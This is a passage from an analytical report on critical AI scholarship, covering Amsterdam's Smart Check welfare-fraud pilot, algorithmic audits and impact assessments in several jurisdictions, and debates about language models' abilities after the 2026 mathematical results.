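The city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, in late 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop. It thought that using age and similar variables to predict fraud was discriminatory, and argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

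The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the council's role as crucial. That is true of the list of variables, but the city did not follow the council's main advice, which was to end the project. Elected politicians had even less influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start and had no vote on it.

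At a fraud rate of 3 per cent, about 48 of the pilot's nearly 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent, but the model scored all of them. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, so the model added less intrusion than the council's argument implies. Whether the added intrusion was worth it depends on how people weigh privacy against debt and public money, and a more accurate model would not have settled that for the council.

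De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Its distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions, which they still fundamentally rejected.

### Should the city have built it at all?

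The officials' best argument is that without a model, the city relies on a biased manual process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process," which the city's own test found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. A model is also easier to test than a caseworker, because evaluators can rerun it on the same applications with different weights.

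This argument works against anyone who thinks the old process was fair, but the applicants' council had always called it discriminatory, according to Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a person's life, and officials' distrust of applicants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He wrote that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Such biases become harder to detect as the groups are divided further, because each contains fewer people. He also argued that a government cannot legitimately use past data to judge citizens' future behaviour. This second objection applies less well to Smart Check, because the model estimated whether an application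 already contained a problem, which an investigator could check.

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would need much of the same data and would also make mistakes, but a mistake might mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. Asking this question is a practical way to avoid the solutionism trap, because the city has to choose a problem before it chooses a technology.

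Amnesty International wants governments to ban all risk profiling in social security. It argues that predictions from historical data inevitably single out marginalised groups, and that technical corrections cannot remove the bias. The original model and the results for parents support this argument. The pilot supports it less clearly, because the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals disproportionately often. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has advised ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. According to NL Times, a Dutch commission on data-driven profiling warned in 2026 of lasting social damage without strong safeguards, but accepted that stopping the practice would significantly affect public agencies.

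If nobody can identify fraud reliably, as Amnesty International argues, caseworkers' suspicions are doubtful too. A critic quoted in Werkend NL (2022) recommends random selection as a simpler and fairer alternative. It removes prejudice from the choice of whom to check, but if 7 per cent of applications contain a serious problem, 100 random checks would find about seven and trouble about 93 people unnecessarily.

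A small number of random checks could still show what caseworkers miss and whom they suspect too readily. Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has it, and announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. The city had also promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Amsterdam was right to stop, because in the pilot the model showed no clear advantage over caseworkers to weigh against its risks. If it had worked well, the city would still have needed to answer the objection about proportionality from the applicants' council, which good results alone would not have done.

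### What each assessment missed

The critics predicted discrimination but not which groups it would affect. Counting wrongful flags in each group revealed that the bias reversed after reweighting, and that caseworkers and the original model erred against different groups. Nobody could have learned this from the city's plans or from interviews. Without those counts, the city might have dropped the model and gone on assuming that its caseworkers were fair.

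The label "investigation-worthy" went largely unquestioned in the technical evaluation. The evaluation could compare error rates for men and women, but it did not address whether a forgotten form should count as fraud or whether applicants should have a veto. Equalising false positive shares was a political decision, and officials made it before elected politicians had discussed the system. The city had completed privacy and human rights impact assessments, and IJmker worried that its many protocols had obscured such questions.

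One pilot cannot prove that a fair welfare model is impossible. Another year of work might have fixed the threshold and reduced the bias, or produced a different bias. The pilot also cannot show how such models usually behave, since Amsterdam was unusually careful and open, and other authorities may do worse. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively few. Nobody has published a comparison of how applicants fared under Smart Check and under the caseworkers who took over again, so it is unknown whether stopping the model left them better off.

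## Documentation, audits and impact assessments

People who build, buy and regulate AI systems encounter many of the critical scholars' questions in documents such as Amsterdam's two impact assessments for Smart Check. The table lists six kinds of document, which differ a good deal in who checks the answers.

| Document | What it covers | Who completes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people made a dataset, and which uses suit it | The dataset's makers | Usually nobody |
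| Model card | What a model is for, and how well it works for different groups | The developer | Usually nobody |
| System card | What a model can do, which dangers the company tested for, and its safeguards | The developer | Outside testers, for some parts |
| Canadian algorithmic impact assessment | How far an automated decision could affect people | The government department that will use the system | Outside experts, if the expected effects are large enough |
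| New York bias audit | Whether a hiring tool favours one race or sex | An auditor hired for the purpose | A city agency |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Whom a high-risk system could harm, and how | The organisation that will use it | A national authority receives the results |

### From datasheets to system cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and six colleagues, including Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach, proposed that dataset makers publish a datasheet for each dataset, as electronics manufacturers do for each component. The makers would answer questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. They would state who funded it, how much the data collectors were paid, and whether the people described in it consented. ImageNet's makers, for example, would have had to disclose that nobody had asked the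 people in its photographs for consent.

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, again including Gebru, proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a one- or two-page document that describes the uses the developer intended for a model and those the developer advises against. It also reports test results separately for groups such as older women or people with darker skin.

Companies with leading models now publish system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns such documents into trading cards to help readers compare companies and spot gaps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. The company decides what to test and what to publish, so if a card leaves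 out a topic, readers often can't tell whether the company found no problem or didn't test for one.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures such gaps by scoring companies on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the finished model's effects on the economy. Companies can submit a report on themselves, which the researchers score and discuss with them. If a company declines, the researchers collect what it has published.

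| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell how much a good result was due to test answers in the training data.

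The 17-point fall probably overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators and raised the bar for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. However, some information did disappear. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

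The 2024 edition is better evidence that asking companies for information can lead them to disclose it. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score does not show that its models are safer or fairer than other companies' models.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required algorithmic impact assessments since 2020, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department starts using a system to make or support decisions about people, its staff answer a long questionnaire about the decision, the algorithm, the data and the likely effects. Each answer earns points, and the percentage of possible points determines which of four levels the system is assigned. Level I is for decisions with small, easily reversed effects, and Level IV is for decisions with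 very serious, irreversible effects. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, and a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department publishes the completed assessment.

A department also earns points for precautions, such as consulting people and testing its data for bias. If it gets at least 80 per cent of those points, the questionnaire cuts the system's impact score by 15 per cent. Suppose a system for processing permits scores 55 per cent, which puts it at Level III. The reduction brings the score to about 47 per cent, which is Level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The precautions may well make the system safer, but the reduction depends on their total points, so a department can get it without having dealt with the harm that matters most to applicants.

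### How an assessment defines an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is partly a product of the assessment itself. It is a standard measurement, like the Canadian score, that stands in for the harms particular people experience in their own circumstances. This lets organisations compare projects and act on the results.

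In an environmental assessment of a proposed factory, for example, the company's consultants estimate how much pollution the factory would add to a river, compared with not building it. The added pollution is the impact. The assessment does not measure the harms that might follow, such as a child's illness, a ruined crop or the loss of a place to swim. The pollution would be real, but Metcalf and colleagues argue that regulators, companies and experts had to agree to count it, and that some of these groups had more power than others over what to count.

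They add that an assessment does not make anyone accountable unless it goes to a "forum", a body that can question it and order changes, as American environmental agencies can. When a company commissions an assessment of its effects on human rights, it usually decides for itself what to do about the findings, although it may fear bad publicity. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a longer report by the same researchers, divides impact assessments into ten parts, including who carries them out, whether the public can read them and what redress follows.

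Work on construct validity shows that every measurement stands in for something else, so a critic of an assessment has to name a harm it leaves out, not merely point out that its impacts are constructed. Metcalf and colleagues want people who may be affected to help define the impacts, along with several kinds of expert, and want the definitions to stay as close as possible to real harms. They do not say how close the definitions must be, or who should decide if affected people and experts disagree.

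### The European duty

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a national market surveillance authority, but the article does not require its approval before they use the system. A city that built another model like Smart Check would almost certainly have to complete this assessment.

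No organisation has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 27 covers only systems on that list, which includes uses in employment, education and essential services. The later date of 2 August 2028, explained in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, applies to AI inside regulated products and does not affect this duty.

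EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that the duty survived pressure to weaken or abolish it. However, organisations may refer to the data protection assessments they already make, and EDRi worries that some will look only at data protection risks. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the amendments more neutrally as "greater allowances". EDRi's worry is reasonable, because an official who asks only whether a city may lawfully use applicants' data could easily fail to consider whether a forgotten form should count as fraud. The European Commission has said it is preparing guidelines with a template, and the template's questions will probably affect what organisations look for.

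### New York's missing audits

New York City's rules for hiring software, Local Law 144, are older, so there is more evidence about how they work. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must post on their websites a summary of an independent audit done within the past year.

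Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice. Outsiders could not know whether the 373 employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score.

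Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer that has not published an audit has broken the law. The employer may not use such tools, may have sent its notices by email, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. An employer might keep a bad audit private because a discrimination case prompted by it could cost much more than the fine, which at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year.

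### Inside the published audits

In a later and wider search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio.

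At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The other 4 per cent is about 15 low ratios, and they came from only 13 reports, an average of more than one per report. Employers with worse results may also have decided not to publish them.

Missing data make the ratios harder to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios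 could have been below 0.8. That assumes the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the team assumed instead that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28 per cent.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's. The audit would not show this disparity, because it uses the median while employers set their own cut-offs.

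An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several companies' data and includes little or none of the employer's own. If there is not enough real data, the auditor can use test data. In some cases the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which favours no group and so provides no evidence about the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

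The law also limits what can count as an impact. If a video interview tool marks down a deaf applicant because of how she speaks, she is harmed, but the audit covers only race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the law. This finding supports Metcalf and colleagues' point about power.

### The official reviews

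In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

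Enforcement depended on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department, which is one likely reason for the lack of complaints. That lack is therefore weak evidence that applicants had no problems.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In a November warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the new activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions. It is too early to say whether more employers will publish audits.

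### Who can run an independent test

An outsider who wants to test an AI system without relying on its maker's documents needs computing power, access to the model and money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) presents a framework for examining who controls these resources, on what terms evaluators get them, whether they are good enough for the purpose, and how much independence they allow. The researchers applied it to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and found four arrangements.

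| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study led from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluators | Outsiders, if the project needs any | IrokoBench, a set of African language tests, used computing credits from five providers |
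| Constrained independence | The evaluators | The evaluators, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluators | The EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed |

Some projects needed little computing power. Sunbird's study of how much data a speech model needs took about 20 hours of processor time, and the Barcelona team used a single consumer graphics card. The terms of access were sometimes a bigger obstacle. Masakhane, an African research community, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' commercial services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers could study the models' answers but not their internal workings, and no document shows that they could renew the credits. Evaluators in this position may hesitate to publish findings that might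 annoy the provider. Funding was temporary in all 12 projects, so even good teams could not count on testing the next model.

The joint tests show that an institute can contribute a great deal without being able to run the test itself. In July 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a test of AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and there is no record that Kenya ran any model. There is also no record that Canada ran one in any of the three tests, so differences in national wealth cannot fully explain who ran the models. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring tools.

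Adan and colleagues relied mainly on published documents, so they cannot tell whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. They define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, and acknowledge that some of the link they found between independence and control of resources follows from this definition. Their ratings also depend on treating a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, on the grounds that a funder can't normally withdraw it midway. But a foundation can still refuse to renew a grant, just as a company can refuse to renew credits.

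### Paperwork as cover and as evidence

Some critics think documents like these mainly make systems look legitimate, and call the practice "audit washing". The New York audits provide examples. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

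Defenders reply that a published document gives other people something to contest, and the same audits support this view. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible violations because employers had posted their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing applicants mattered because the law requires auditors to count them. In Amsterdam, journalists used the city's records to test its claims about fairness.

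The reply is convincing for documents that contain figures and methods, which other people can recalculate or challenge, but much weaker for a bare statement that a tool has passed. Even good figures are of little use once they are taken down, and some New York employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them in a public archive.

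An archive would make it easier to find evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool unless another law prevents it. Local Law 144 does not give rejected applicants a right to sue, so they would have to complain to the city or bring a case under ordinary discrimination law.

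## What critical scholars say about AI's abilities

Many critical scholars have made claims about AI's abilities. These claims are easier to test than judgements about justice. Some scholars say language models imitate language without understanding it, and others compare the models to markets and libraries. A third group accuses critics of helping to sell AI by believing its makers' claims.

### Stochastic parrots

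In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning, because they are used to sentences coming from a person.

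Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier with a thought experiment in what the journalist Elizabeth Weil calls "the octopus paper". An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the person it is writing to, who has only some sticks and asks for advice, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

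This position is strongest as a warning that people are easily fooled. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly swapped pronouns and added stock phrases. It turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", and many users felt understood. Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, traces the same habit of finding meaning in nonsense to horoscopes and divination, and thinks it affects researchers as well as lay people.

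Bender is equally wary of benchmarks. People who claim that a model can reason are usually extrapolating from its score on a finite set of questions. Unless someone can explain how the system gets its answers, she argues, the testers may be attributing reasoning to a program that only models which words follow which. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies profit from this confusion.

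According to the 2021 paper, a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who admires the paper, goes through this passage line by line in *🎯🦜*. Salvaggio accepts the point about intention, because a model writes only when prompted, but finds the point about the reader hardest to accept, because companies use people's ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

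There is also evidence against the point about the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new position. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but the model had learned to represent the board from sequences of symbols alone.

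Training has changed as well. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) accepts the parrot label for early models, which had learned only to predict the next token in text from the internet. Developers now also give models problems with checkable answers and adjust their weights to make successful attempts more likely. The models still produce one token at a time, but the probabilities no longer reflect only how people write. Salvaggio has moved somewhat in the same direction, describing in *On flocks* "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of several agents.

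### Markets and libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to treat language models as minds in the making. They compare the models to print and libraries, which give people access to what others have written, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A market price lets a baker react to a bad harvest abroad without knowing about it, but the price leaves out almost everything else, including harm to the climate. A language model condenses a huge body of text in a similarly useful and incomplete way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

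This comparison lets people ask good questions about models without first settling whether they understand anything. Writers and distributors need each other, but each side gains if the other's work is cheap, so Farrell and colleagues ask who will profit when a few companies own systems that process everyone's writing. They also note that libel law, peer review and deposit insurance exist because people pushed for them.

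Along with the comparison, they claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, that "scaling" (using more data and computing power) won't change this, and that the models tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) repeats that seeing the models as future agents is a category error, and Shalizi (2025) calls the models "a new form of information retrieval".

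Comparing AI to a library does not require claiming that AI does not act. A company also condenses what many people know, yet it signs contracts and sues its rivals. An AI agent that spends hours in design software, as the agents on the Remote Labor Index do, uses other people's work as a library's readers do, but unlike a library, it also acts.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and spreads it. A critic who warns that an advertising company can control people's minds, for example, helps the company sell its services. Offert and Dhaliwal say that the interests of critics and companies align, because critics need worrying developments to criticise and companies use the worry to make their products look powerful. They think the boldest example is OpenAI chief executive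 Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate.

Criti-hype can also lead critics to study the wrong things. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which Vinsel complains that scholars who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now. In its public register, for example, Amsterdam rated its welfare model, Smart Check, above its caseworkers. A critic who believed this might have warned of a welfare office that sees everything and overlooked the pilot's disappointing results.

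Vinsel's warning is a reason to check companies' claims, but it does not show whether they are true. A critic who assumes that every impressive claim is false has not checked them, and in 2026 that assumption led to serious mistakes.

### The record of 2026

By September 2026, Scientific American had published Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* (2026), which asks what happens when machines surpass the most brilliant human minds. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics. These figures come from two critics, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*.

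On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions this proof only in passing, and Mowshowitz had not yet examined it. He writes that it came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

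Open problems avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because they had no published solution that could have leaked into the training data. Offert and Dhaliwal's objection to judging a system by a single output also does not apply here, because one valid proof shows that the system can produce one.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own daily work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. In October the two leading models averaged 65 per cent of the available marks. In November all six models that Hong tested fell short of the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

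A model can earn most of the marks and still never produce acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an employee has to meet all of them. A model that meets each one 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten in about 14 per cent of attempts (0.82¹⁰). At 65 per cent, it would do so in little more than 1 per cent.

Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff may be strict about work they do themselves. But Hong describes specific faults. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

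The two sets of results are compatible. Only one attempt at a proof has to succeed, and a computer can reject the failures, while an employee has to do acceptable work nearly every time and often has to decide what counts as acceptable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says Fable 5.2 is "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds large gaps, but says they no longer involve simple errors or made-up facts.

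In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes using AI models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and prove things. They still need considerable supervision, so he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

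### Which predictions failed

In December 2024, WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reported Bender's view that these systems don't reason or create. If reasoning means producing long valid arguments, and creating means producing something new that experts value, the proofs of 2026 refute that view. She could reply that the model still doesn't understand its proof. That may be true, but then "understanding" no longer predicts what a model will fail to do, whereas the octopus story was persuasive because the octopus failed at something practical.

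Bender's explanation for high benchmark scores is also weak. A tester can mistake a lucky pattern of words for reasoning, but a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. She is right that nobody has a full theory of how the models produce proofs, but the proofs are valid without one. In her January 2026 article, she also says that the technologies grouped together as AI are separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of a chess program and a face-matching program, but much less true of the models Idrissi uses, which handle references, code and proofs alike.

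Farrell and colleagues' claim about novelty failed in the most demanding case available, since the solution to an open problem is by definition missing from the training data. Their claim about scaling is harder to judge because developers changed their training methods as well as adding computing power, so scaling alone was arguably never tested. They also said that made-up facts were endemic because the models have no conception of truth and falsity. Even if that is so, it matters less in mathematics, where an external checker can verify the models' answers.

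Expectations in August 2025 that progress would soon level off also proved wrong, as AI was much better fifteen months later. In a passage from that August, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell conceded that the models had improved but took comfort that "even Sam Altman has started soft-pedaling the AGI talk". The New Yorker ran an article the same month called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, one of many on the list of press coverage that Bender keeps on her *Media* page.

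The headline of Hanna and Bender's December 2025 piece for the Japanese edition of Wired is a prediction that productivity gains from AI will turn out to be an illusion. That prediction has not yet been settled. Idrissi, who finds the models useful, considers the headline too sweeping, but Hong and colleagues agree that AI's economic effect seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

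### Which conclusions need AI to be weak

These failures damage critical scholarship less than they might seem to. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists the risks that the 2021 paper identified: environmental costs, financial costs that keep many researchers out, undocumented datasets full of dominant viewpoints, text that reproduces oppression, and text that misleads people. All of these risks could exist even if the model understood language. Its electricity use, for example, would be the same.

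The table sorts the main conclusions in critical work on AI by how they relate to its abilities.

| Conclusion | Relation to AI's abilities | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models only recombine familiar text, so they cannot do original intellectual work | Depends on AI being weak | Refuted in mathematics |
| Organisations that replace whole jobs with AI will get worse work | Depends on AI being weak | Supported by Epoch's tests, but could change with the next model |
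| Data workers are badly paid and some suffer psychological harm | Independent | A better model does not undo the harm of reading violent text |
| Companies used recordings, pictures and writing without consent | Independent | Unaffected by what the model can do with them |
| Data centres strain some local supplies of water and power | Mostly independent | Depends on the site, and on how much people use AI |
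| A few companies control the most important systems | Grows with ability | More is at stake when the systems can do more |
| Workers lose income or bargaining power | Grows with ability | Employers can replace more tasks |
| People rely on results that they cannot check | Grows with ability | Errors become rarer but harder to spot |

As AI becomes more capable, critics may need different reasons for the same conclusion. Bender told the Spanish newspaper El Mundo in December 2025 that companies can use AI as an excuse to harm workers. If a company replaces its illustrators with a tool that draws badly, evidence that the drawings are poor may help the illustrators. A union that relied only on this evidence would have no argument left once a model that draws well came out. The illustrators would then have to argue about who should share in the savings or whether the company should have had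 their drawings in the first place.

Some of the mathematicians who criticize the models most sharply already assume that they are capable. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) opposes them because of the environmental harm they cause and the conduct of the companies that make them. (Andrew Ng is a doctoral student in Bonn, not the well-known AI researcher of the same name.) He wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who tries to improve human understanding of mathematics, and to change how mathematicians get credit accordingly. Idrissi is enthusiastic about some of the tools but "extremely concerned" about their environmental, economic and political consequences.

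DeMillo and Lipton's objection gets stronger as AI produces more proofs. Almost fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. This takes human attention, which is scarce. If a referee needed 40 hours for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years for one person working full time. Ten times as many manuscripts would take ten times as long to read, even if every proof were correct.

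Critics who call machine-produced proofs "dead logical artifacts" go too far. The proof-checking program Lean can do much of the work of verifying a proof, which leaves people more time to understand it, and mathematicians can still learn from a proof that a machine found. But a machine-checked proof establishes only the statement that someone entered into the program, so people still have to confirm that this is the statement they cared about. Researchers who test AI models for stereotyping face a similar problem when they check whether a score measures what they meant it to measure.

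### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critical scholars object to warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the parrots paper, published a statement in reply. That August, Bender and Hanna wrote an article for Scientific American headed "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Farrell and colleagues say that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems".

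Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

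People were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. A sample this large would probably have revealed a substantial distraction effect.

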